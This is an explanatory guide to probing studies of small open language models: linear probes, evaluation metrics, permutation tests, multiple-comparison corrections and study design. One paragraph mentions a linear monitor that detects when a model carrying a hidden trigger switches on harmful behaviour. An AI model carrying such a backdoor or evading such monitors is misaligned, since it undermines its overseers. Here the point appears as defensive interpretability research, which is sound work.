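# How to run and report small-scale probing studies of open language models

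## What a probing study of a small language model does

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. A probing study tests whether those numbers contain information about a particular property of the text, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. The researcher collects sentences labelled for that property, records the numbers the model computes on them, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the numbers alone. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, a classifier of that kind can recover the property from the model's internal numbers.

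In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Probing has stayed popular because it takes little compute and works on almost any model. Its weakness is that a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a fixed vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-1B is an open model from the research group EleutherAI with about one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has 16 layers, and each of its vectors holds 2,048 numbers.

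Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: each position receives a weighted mix of material from itself and earlier positions, never from later ones. Then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

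$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the vector from the initial lookup. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

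From here on, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, so the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" give 80 activations.

In this formula, the MLP uses only the vector at its own position. Before the first layer, the vector at "cabinet" is the same in that opening as in "The key to the cabinet", because the token is the same. Any later difference at "cabinet" must therefore have come through attention from earlier in the sentence.

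### One study, from sentences to a score

The two openings come from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which traces how Pythia models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. The correct verb is "is" when the subject is "key" and "are" when it is "keys"; "cabinet" is there as a distraction. A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right verb the higher probability in both sentences. Fully trained Pythia-1B got 94.8% of pairs right.

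This makes agreement a convenient running example. The question is whether a probe can decode the subject's grammatical number at the verb position of a model with about one billion parameters. "Verb position" means the last token before the verb ("cabinet" above), because the model predicts the verb from the vector there. One token later, the probe could get the number from "is" or "are" itself. Pythia-1B picks the verb well enough that some form of the information must be present at the verb position by the last layer. The remaining questions are at which layers a simple probe can read it and how much of the probe's score comes from the model's training.

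The example study is imaginary. It uses a model with the shape of Pythia-1B, and all its data sizes and scores are invented.

In this invented example, the researcher first writes 2,000 sentence openings, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and varies the noun before the verb independently of the subject. The label $y$ is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The researcher sets aside 400 openings for testing and uses the other 1,600 for training.

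Next, the researcher runs the model on every opening and saves the last token's activation at one layer, say layer 10. The result is a table with 2,000 rows (an invented number) and 2,048 columns, plus a column of labels. The researcher then trains only the probe, keeping the model's weights frozen.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

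In words, it multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in the activation $h$ by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy on the $n$ training examples small:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big].$$

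The training loss penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily. The probe divides a 2,048-dimensional space with one flat boundary, with "plural" on one side and "singular" on the other. For a property with more than two values, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per value, and the softmax function replaces $\sigma$. For a numerical property, the probe drops $\sigma$ and outputs $w^\top h + b$ directly.

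Finally, the researcher tests the probe on the test openings. Even a perfect score on the training openings would not show that the probe had found a real pattern, because it has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 1,600 training examples (an invented figure). With fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, including one made by tossing coins. If the probe labels 364 of the 400 test openings correctly, its held-out accuracy is 91% (invented figures).

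Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar real study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained a number probe at the last token before the verb in Pythia-410M, a smaller model in the same family. They used 29,985 Wikipedia sentences, 23,987 for training and 5,998 for testing, and no opening appeared in both sets. The probe reached a held-out accuracy of about 0.93.

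### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It should be compared with the score from always giving the most common label. Only a third of the sentences in Wang and colleagues' data have singular verbs, so always answering "plural" scores 0.669, compared with their 0.93. In the running example, where the invented data is balanced, always giving the same answer scores 0.5.

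AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe's outputs rank plural examples above singular ones. The curve plots the share of plural examples the probe correctly labels plural against the share of singular examples it wrongly labels plural, as the cut-off for answering "plural" moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen plural example gets a higher output than a randomly chosen singular one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

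Accuracy and AUROC can differ on the same outputs. In an invented example, a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for two plurals, and 0.6 and 0.1 for two singulars. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, so accuracy is 50%. But the plural has the higher output in three of the four plural–singular pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC captures information in the ranking that accuracy at this cut-off misses. It also doesn't shift just because one label is rarer than the other, so it is useful for unbalanced data.

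For numerical properties the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true test values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues got 0.890 at the best layer when they predicted how common a token is (the logarithm of its frequency), but only 0.157 for a subtler statistic, the information that the token two places back adds about the current one.

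Despite its name, $R^2$ can be negative, and it has no lower limit. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of very small models, reports −12.3 for a probe that counted distracting nouns in sentences unlike those it was trained on. A negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the activations lack the information. When Wang and colleagues centred their activations on zero but left the target values uncentred, some probes' predictions were off by a constant amount. This made $R^2$ negative but barely changed the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

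### From the score to a claim

Suppose the example probe scores 91%. To explain what this implies about the model, Belinkov's review first lists everything that went into the score. The original model $f$ was trained on an original task and dataset, and the probe $g$ was trained on a second task and dataset. The model's layer-$\ell$ activations $f_\ell(x)$ are the only link between the two.

| Component | Belinkov's symbol | In the running example |
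|---|---|---|
| Original task | $x \mapsto y$ | predict the next token |
| Original dataset | $\mathcal{D}_O$ | the model's training text |
| Original model | $f$ | a model with about one billion parameters |
| Activations | $f_\ell(x)$ | the layer-10 vector at the verb position |
| Probing task | $f_\ell(x) \mapsto z$ | predict singular or plural |
| Probing dataset | $\mathcal{D}_P$ | 2,000 labelled openings (invented) |
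| Probe | $g$ | a linear classifier |
| Probing performance | $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$ | 91% held-out accuracy (invented) |

The score in the last row has four arguments, and changing the probe, the set of openings or the training text could change it. Yet people usually report it as a fact about $f$ alone. Belinkov also found that researchers had taken good scores as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of the activations, often without defining those words. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

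*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) proposes replacing the vague claim with a testable one: the activations have features that are (1) predictive of the property and (2) accessible to a specific family of functions, such as linear ones, (3) trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, and that (4) generalize to held-out examples (5) better than a baseline. A baseline is the same analysis run on something that lacks what the researcher wants to claim. In this report, "decodable" means that a stated kind of probe can predict the property from the activations, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline.

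The kind of probe matters because, if an activation preserves the whole sentence in some form, a powerful enough probe can compute from it anything that could be computed from the sentence itself. Hewitt's analogy is a camera, which nobody would say has learned to recognize objects just because a neural network can label its photographs.

Even with a linear probe, four rival explanations can produce a high score:

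- The probe may have memorized which words go with which label, a possibility that control tasks (the same inputs with random labels) are built to expose.
- The words alone may suffice: in Wang and colleagues' data, a rule that looks only at the last word before the verb scores 0.847, and static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, offer a more general check.
- The architecture may suffice, because even an untrained network with random weights mixes earlier words into each position, and a probe can sometimes dig the property out of the mix.
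- Chance may suffice, since a researcher who tries many properties at 16 layers and reports the best result will eventually find a good-looking one by luck.

Ruling out all four would show that training put the property there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Wang and colleagues followed Pythia-410M through its training and found that the decodability of subject number rose fastest around step 297, and the model's accuracy at choosing verbs around step 1,414. The two measurements used different sentences, so the exact gap shouldn't be given much weight, but a probe could apparently decode the number well before the model's verb choices reflected it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* likewise found properties that a probe could decode but that its models did not need for their task. Determining whether a model uses a property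 requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run.

For some purposes, we don't need to know whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor for a model with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. That is enough for someone who only wants an alarm, but detection alone wouldn't explain how a model picks "are" over "is".

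### Why small models, and how open

Probing requires access to activations, which companies generally don't provide if they offer a model only through a website or a paid interface. Probing studies therefore rely on small open models, meaning language models with downloadable weights and up to about 8 billion parameters, which a researcher can study on one graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16.

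The computing requirements are also modest. Wang and colleagues ran everything on machines with a single graphics card. Their reported experiments covered 12 properties and 19 training checkpoints in each of two models, plus the agreement study, and took roughly 155 hours of graphics-card time. A realistic plan should allow for more, since the whole project used four to five times as much, including preliminary and failed runs. Probing one property in one finished model should take a small fraction of the 155 hours.

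Repeatability is the other reason. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, but downloaded weights stay the same, so another researcher can run the same sentences through the same network. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that replicability should matter more than benchmark scores when choosing a model, and they recommend starting with smaller, open models. Their advice is for social scientists, but it applies at least as well to probing, where the model itself is the object of study.

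An "open" model may be open-weight or fully open. An open-weight model comes with its parameters and often little else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, its training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. An open-weight release can leave the training data, Belinkov's $\mathcal{D}_O$, unspecified. The researcher then can't check how often the probed words occurred in training, or whether the test sentences were in the training text. The comparison between steps 297 and 1,414 required checkpoints.

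The main open-weight families in interpretability work are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's older GPT-2. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used all four to study subject-verb agreement, though its Gemma model (9 billion parameters) and Qwen model (32 billion) are too large to count as small in this report.

Pythia remains the default fully open model family. It dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but its training text is public, and both agreement studies from autumn 2026 still used it. *Olmo 3*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2025, is a much more capable family, and researchers can trace its outputs back to the training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Swiss model with public data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but users must agree to a usage policy to download the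 final versions.

The newest release is Olmicro, also from the Allen Institute. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a suite of five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for research on modest hardware. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, it includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and one of the five models has 1.4 billion parameters, about the right size for the running example. Unlike the transformers described above, Olmicro replaces attention in four out of every five layers with a recurrent module, which carries a running summary from token to token. Subject number may therefore reach the verb position by a different route than in Pythia, so we can't assume that a probing result from one holds for the other.

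## Testing a few properties or surveying many

Once a researcher has chosen a model and saved its activations, testing another property on the same sentences takes only one more column of labels and a few more probes. A study that began with subject number can therefore easily grow to include tense, negation, sentence length and sentiment, at every layer. The alternative is to test only one to three properties and put the effort into better sentences, more baselines and more models. A survey tests more properties, but it is more likely to produce a good score by chance and leaves less time to check each result.

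### How often chance produces a good score

To find out whether chance could explain a score, the researcher can shuffle the labels. Shuffling breaks any link between the sentences and the property, so a probe trained and tested on shuffled labels shows what score arises when there is nothing to find. Each such repetition is a null run. If $b$ of $B$ null runs score at least as high as the real probe, the Monte Carlo p-value is

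$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least this high if there is nothing to find. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula needs the added ones. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the null scores. It is equally likely to land in any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it lands in the top $b+1$ with probability $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The simpler formula, $b/B$, gives values that are too small. With 20 null runs and a cut-off of 0.05, it produces false positives 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. It can also give exactly zero, which stays significant after any later correction. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist who tests 30,000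 genes with 1,000 shuffles each gets about 30 zeros even if no gene has any effect.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the shuffles differ from one another and from the original labelling. If shuffles can repeat, the formula is slightly conservative, but with 2,000 sentences repeats almost never occur. Shuffling the labels of related sentences separately is a more serious mistake. Suppose ten of the openings have "keys" as their subject, so all ten are plural and the real probe can benefit from the repeated noun. If the researcher shuffles their labels one by one, the null probes lose that advantage and the real probe looks better than it should. The remedy in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a brain-imaging paper, is to shuffle whole blocks of equal size, so that the ten "keys" openings always share a label, much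 as they would in a control task.

Now suppose the study tests 20 properties at each of 24 layers, for a total of 480 tests. If the model encodes none of these properties, the researcher should still expect $480 \times 0.05 = 24$ significant results. The chance of at least one false positive in $M$ independent tests is $1 - 0.95^M$, which is 14% for three tests and nearly 100% for 480.

The 480 tests aren't independent, though. Each layer adds its output to the activations from the layer before, so the activations at layers 10 and 11 are very similar, and a probe that scores well by chance at one will often do so at the other. There are still 24 false positives on average, but they cluster at neighbouring layers for the same property. In the extreme case, all 24 belong to a single property, which then looks decodable at every layer. Good scores at neighbouring layers are therefore much weaker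 evidence than the same number of good scores on fresh sentences.

Other interpretability methods involve far more tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, can yield 32,000 features for one model. At the 0.05 level, about 1,600 of them would appear related to any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticizes researchers for often reporting such correlations without accounting for how many they tested.

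### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 480 tests, a p-value must be no higher than $0.05/480 = 1/9{,}600$, or about 0.0001. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole set at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits their share. It sorts the $M$ p-values from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(M)}$, finds the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,i/M$, and accepts that result and all those before it. Equivalently, it gives each result the adjusted value

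$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{p_{(j)} \, M}{j}$$

and accepts those at or below 0.05. Take five invented p-values: 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.036 and 0.20. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.01, so only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass.

The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. This rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study, so even when it is controlled at 5%, a particular list of 40 accepted results could contain more than two false ones. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that the procedure is popular in exploratory work because it misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, applies it across all the permutation tests for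 each model.

The maximum-statistic test has a long history in brain imaging, where one scan produces thousands of tests. In each null run, the researcher shuffles the labels, refits all 480 probes and keeps only the highest of the 480 scores. The corrected p-value of a real score comes from the same formula as before, except that $b$ now counts the null runs whose *highest* score matched or beat it. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains why this works. The highest of 480 scores stays below a threshold only if all 480 do, so if the null maximum passes a threshold in 5% of runs, that threshold gives a 5% chance of at least one false positive. The tests needn't be independent, but the researcher must use the same shuffled order at every layer, and for all properties labelled on the same sentences, so that the null scores are correlated in the same way as the real ones.

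### What the corrections cost

With $B$ null runs, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. A survey of 480 tests needs at least 9,599 null runs to reach the Bonferroni cut-off of $0.05/480 = 1/9{,}600$. At 480 probes per run, that is about 4.6 million probes. A researcher who stops at 999 runs can't get a significant result even from a perfect probe, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, about ten times the cut-off. Testing three properties at one preselected layer has a cut-off of $0.05/3 = 1/60$, so it needs at least 59 null runs, or 177 probes.

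The maximum statistic doesn't require dividing the 0.05 threshold by 480, because the null scores already account for the number of tests. It needs at least 19 runs (9,120 probes), since the lowest possible p-value is then $1/20 = 0.05$. Nineteen is too few in practice, because another set of 19 shuffles could easily reverse a close decision. With 999 runs, a p-value near 0.05 is accurate to about ±0.014, and the survey needs about 480,000 probes, roughly a tenth of what Bonferroni requires. The number of runs Benjamini–Hochberg needs depends on how many tests succeed. If 48 of the 480 reach the lowest possible p-value, the cut-off for the 48th is 0.005, and 199 runs are enough because $1/200 = 0.005$.

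Even millions of null runs are feasible if the linear probe uses ridge regression, which computes its weights directly as $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$. Here $X$ is the table of activations, $Y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Shuffling the labels changes only $Y$, so the researcher can compute $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$ once per layer, and each null run then takes little more than a matrix multiplication. A logistic probe like the one in the running example has no such formula and needs a new fit for every null run.

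Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016) compared six other shortcuts in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*. One stops shuffling for a test once a set number of null scores have exceeded the real one, which saves computation on tests that are unlikely to be significant. Another fits a smooth curve to the highest null scores and uses it to estimate p-values below the floor of $1/(B+1)$. All six kept the false-positive rate at the intended level, and Winkler and colleagues recommend the fitted curve for p-values corrected for many tests. They tested these methods on linear models of brain images, so someone using them on probes should first compare a few results with a full set of null runs.

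Besides computing time, another drawback is that stricter cut-offs miss more real effects. The table assumes 400 test sentences, half of them plural, as in the running example. Chance accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

| Design | Tests | Fewest null runs | Accuracy needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property, one layer | 1 | 19 | 54.1% |
| Three properties, one layer, Bonferroni | 3 | 59 | 55.3% |
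| 20 properties, 24 layers, Bonferroni | 480 | 9,599 | 59.3% |
| 20 properties, 24 layers, maximum statistic | 480 | 19 | 57.0% to 59.3% |

A property decoded with 57% accuracy would pass in either of the small studies but fail in the Bonferroni survey. The maximum statistic sets a somewhat lower threshold when layers give similar scores. If all 24 layers gave identical scores, there would effectively be only 20 tests, and the threshold would drop to 57.0%. Bonferroni would still count each layer as a separate test. But the maximum statistic compares every property with the highest null score from the whole survey, so it misses weak effects that Benjamini–Hochberg might keep.

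A survey can lose more statistical power if its scores aren't on a common scale. With only 50 test sentences, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 7 points. One property with a test set that small would supply most of the highest null scores and raise the significance threshold for the other 19. The researcher can prevent this by standardizing each test's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of its null scores, before taking the maximum.

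Westfall and Young's resampling methods, described in *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures*, include a version that uses the lowest p-value instead of the highest score. P-values share a scale, but they take only discrete values, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* warns that this may considerably reduce power. With 999 null runs, no p-value can be below 0.001. If 479 of the 480 tests are independent and have no real effect to detect, at least one of them reaches that minimum in about 38% of null runs, so even a perfect probe in the remaining test gets a corrected p-value of about 0.38.

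Corrections for multiple testing make little difference for strong effects. A probe with 91% accuracy on 400 sentences is 16 standard deviations above chance and meets every threshold in the table. The corrections matter for scores in the fifties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish, describes the false positives that such corrections remove as the easy case. Harder false positives score well above chance but no higher than probes of a network with random weights. The number of runs matters most when testing against random networks, because each null run requires a new untrained network and a new set of activations for every sentence. Fifty-nine such runs may be feasible on one graphics card, but 9,599 probably are not.

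### What a survey can find

Surveys exist because narrow studies are hard to combine. If one group tests tense in GPT-2 and another tests negation in Llama, with different sentences and different probes, nobody can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model, the property or the method. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 probing studies published up to August 2023. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but unevenly. Researchers had tried 72% of the tasks on BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, and only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks.

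Waldis and colleagues built the Holmes benchmark in response, to put many models through the same tests. It has 208 English datasets covering 66 phenomena, grouped into morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, using five random seeds for each probe. Scores varied little between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. To save computing time, they ran control tasks only on models with 10 million to 200 million parameters. The average selectivity (the real score minus the control score) was 0.31.

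No model came first on all five types. The probes did best on morphology and syntax and worse on the other three. Scores rose with model size, with a jump in the Pythia family above about 0.5 billion parameters. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that process text in both directions, like BERT, won 52% of their comparisons with other models, compared with 21% for left-to-right models like GPT-2 and Pythia. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the winning rate by an average of 10% for morphology and lowered it by an average of 3% for semantics. The effect varied widely between models, ranging for morphology from −8% for one version of Llama 2 to +41% for Google's FLAN-UL2.

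A student with a few narrow studies could not have found these patterns, and surveys are best at comparing models. If a dataset contains a shortcut, every model can exploit it, so the ranking may be sound even when the scores are inflated. But larger models usually have wider activations, which give a linear probe more adjustable weights and more room to memorize. Some of the improvement with size could come from the larger probe rather than the model. Control tasks could have helped separate these explanations, but Waldis and colleagues have none for models above 200 million parameters, and the jump in the Pythia scores occurs above that size.

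Surveys also produce maps, which suggest what to study next. A well-known one places parts of speech, parsing, semantic roles and coreference at successively deeper layers of BERT. Without a map, a researcher has little basis for choosing layer 10 over layer 3. But a map can mislead if it leaves out something that varies with what it shows. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this ordering with a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed. They found other, stronger regularities and doubt that depth is the right way to explain how BERT works.

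A survey doesn't have to take much computation. Running all of Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about eight days on a graphics card, six of them to extract activations. FlashHolmes, a reduced version with 1/32 of the training examples, needs about 3% of the computation, and in 95% of cases it shifts a model's rank by at most about 1.5 places. For a small open model, FlashHolmes is a reasonable first step before choosing properties to study more closely.

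### Why each property needs its own data

The main objection to surveys is that probes are easy to run on many properties, but rival explanations have to be ruled out separately for each one. Varying the noun before the verb, as in the running example, helps with subject number but not with negation, where a probe may just detect the word "not", or with sentence length, where the token's position may reveal the answer. A survey of 20 properties therefore needs 20 such analyses and probably 20 sets of sentences. Holmes uses existing datasets, as a survey of its size almost has to, so it inherits any flaws in them.

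*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) instead studied just two properties of a word: its lemma (the dictionary form, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense). It tested both at every layer of 25 models, with three kinds of classifier and in six languages. The English analysis covered 19 of the models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B.

In English, linear probes predicted the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Their accuracy on inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers. A small neural network did better than a linear probe on the lemma but no better on inflection. So the later layers still contain some information about the lemma, in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

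A survey of the last layer alone would have missed this. Many models would have scored low on the lemma, and a reader might have concluded that these models retain little information about which word they are processing. A survey of the first layer would have found high scores for both properties. The control tasks would then have separated them, because selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for the lemma. The low selectivity for the lemma makes sense, because a word almost determines its lemma, and a probe that can recognize words can memorize lemmas as easily as random labels.

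Testing only two properties also left room for follow-up work. Li and Subramani looked at which words the probes got wrong (mostly rare ones), followed both properties through training and tried to change the inflection by editing activations. They measured the effect of those edits on a classifier rather than on the model's output, so the edits don't show that the model uses the information the probes found. Two properties at 32 layers still make 64 tests per model, but Li and Subramani report accuracy at every layer rather than only the best one, and luck can't plausibly produce accuracies above 0.9 at every layer of 19 models.

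Only a broader study can show whether inflection is one of many properties that stay decodable throughout the network or a rare exception.

### When properties overlap

Even with good data for each property, the scores in a survey are hard to compare. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a speech model, wav2vec2, in which probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of labels, and neither score measures how much of the activation the property accounts for, so the gap doesn't show that the model's activations are more about speakers than about sounds.

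Correlated properties make this worse. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech can do well by recognizing words. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the last word before the verb often indicates the number of the subject. A survey of such sentences might list "subject number", "number of the nearest noun" and "subject ends in *s*" as three decodable properties when the activations contain only one of them.

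Shen and colleagues' answer is to turn the probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from all the properties at once, using ridge regression. The score is the unexplained variance, $\mathrm{UV} = 1 - R^2$, or the share of the variation in the activations that the properties fail to predict. The researcher then leaves out one property $k$, refits the regression and records how much worse it gets:

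$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all except } k) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all}).$$

Because every $\Delta_k$ is a share of the same total, the properties are on one scale. $\Delta_k$ is also near zero for a property that is predictive only because it correlates with another, since the regression fits about as well without it.

Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.60 with all properties included, 0.61 without subject number, 0.62 without the number of the nearest noun and 0.70 without either (invented figures). Removing the properties one at a time adds 0.01 and 0.02, but removing both adds 0.10. Either property could explain the remaining 0.07, and the researcher can't tell from these sentences which one does. That would take sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number more often, so the researcher would again have to design data for a particular property.

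In BERT, leaving out either word information (static word embeddings) or grammatical information made the reconstruction worse, and leaving out word information had the larger effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that the decodability of grammar isn't entirely a by-product of word identity. I am a little more cautious, because static embeddings capture words imperfectly and the grammatical labels may pick up some of what they miss.

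In wav2vec2, the encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, although the accuracies had suggested the opposite. The results differed most in a version of the model trained to recognize speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers of that version, but speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

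The method has limits, most of which Shen and colleagues point out. It shows association, not cause, and the linear regression can miss more complicated relationships. The result depends on which properties the researcher thought to include, and a property described by hundreds of numbers has an advantage over one described by a single number. A small share of the variance may also strongly affect the model's output.

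### Exploring first, confirming second

A researcher can get some of the benefits of both designs by splitting the sentences into two halves before looking at any results. The first half is for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses, so the researcher can try all 20 properties at all 24 layers and follow up anything interesting. The researcher then writes down, say, three properties and one layer before running those three tests on the untouched second half. This second stage is confirmatory work, which tests hypotheses already chosen.

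In the running example, each half would have 1,000 openings, 200 of them for testing. If there were no real effects, the best of 480 independent tests on the first half would still average about 61% accuracy by chance. On the second half, the same property at the same layer would score about 50%. If the effect is real, the second-half score is also the one to report, because nobody selected it for being high.

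Splitting the data leaves fewer sentences in each half. With 200 test openings, three confirmatory tests require an accuracy of about 57.5%, compared with 55.3% with all 400. That is still below the 59.3% required for the full survey under Bonferroni, but the probe also has only 800 training examples, which may lower its score. The second half can be used for confirmation only once, because a researcher who sees the three tests fail, picks three more and tries again has run six tests.

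Splitting the data protects against chance results but not against badly designed sentences. If the plural openings happen to be longer than the singular ones, they will be longer in both halves, and the probe will use length to separate them in each.

Preregistration shows readers which tests the researcher planned in advance and how many there were. Before running the confirmatory tests, the researcher deposits a dated plan in a public registry. For a probing study, the plan should name the model, properties, layer, sentences, kind of probe, baselines, number of null runs, correction for multiple comparisons, and the score that would count as failure. The researcher can still report exploratory results, labelled as exploratory.

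*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists preregistration among the reforms that psychology and the social sciences adopted after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Related reforms include registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Preregistration isn't yet standard in research on language models, and it is harder to enforce there than in a clinical trial. Anyone can download Pythia and an existing dataset, run the whole study in an afternoon, and register the plan afterward. A plan is more convincing if the researcher registers it before the test sentences are written, and for a property like subject number, writing 400 new sentences takes little work.

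## A fixed pipeline from labelled examples to scores

A registered plan limits a researcher's choices only if two people could follow it and get the same score. "A linear probe at layer 10" is too vague because it doesn't specify which nouns count as plural, whether the same nouns may appear in training and test data, whether "layer 10" means the tenth layer or the eleventh, or how strongly the fitting procedure penalizes large weights. Each choice can change the score, and a researcher who makes them while looking at results will tend to end up with the combination that scores best, even without intending to cheat.

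Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the effect of such choices on circuit discovery, a related method that searches for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, all taken from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a short standard statement about the circuit's size and location, and two of them chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late ones. Fixing the most influential setting lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. The study covered one model and one task, and probing involves fewer settings, so the figure doesn't carry over to probes. The result is still a good reason to fix every step in advance, including those that seem unimportant.

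### Labels and matched examples

The labelling rule comes first. In the running example, the label is the grammatical number of the subject, but "sheep" has one form for both numbers, "scissors" is always plural, and "team" can take either verb in British English. The simplest rule excludes such nouns. The researcher should write the rule down before running any probe, because dropping "unclear" cases after seeing which ones the probe gets wrong raises the score.

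Automatic labels may measure something other than the intended property. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. With answers limited to 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With twice the limit, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's code could read were correct. Many of the "wrong" answers had reached the token limit before finishing, so a probe could score well by predicting which answers would be long. Kirin also cut each text where the correct number first appeared, so the text's length depended on the label.

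Matched examples differ only in the property of interest. For the running example, the researcher can write openings in sets of four:

- The key to the cabinet
- The key to the cabinets
- The keys to the cabinet
- The keys to the cabinets

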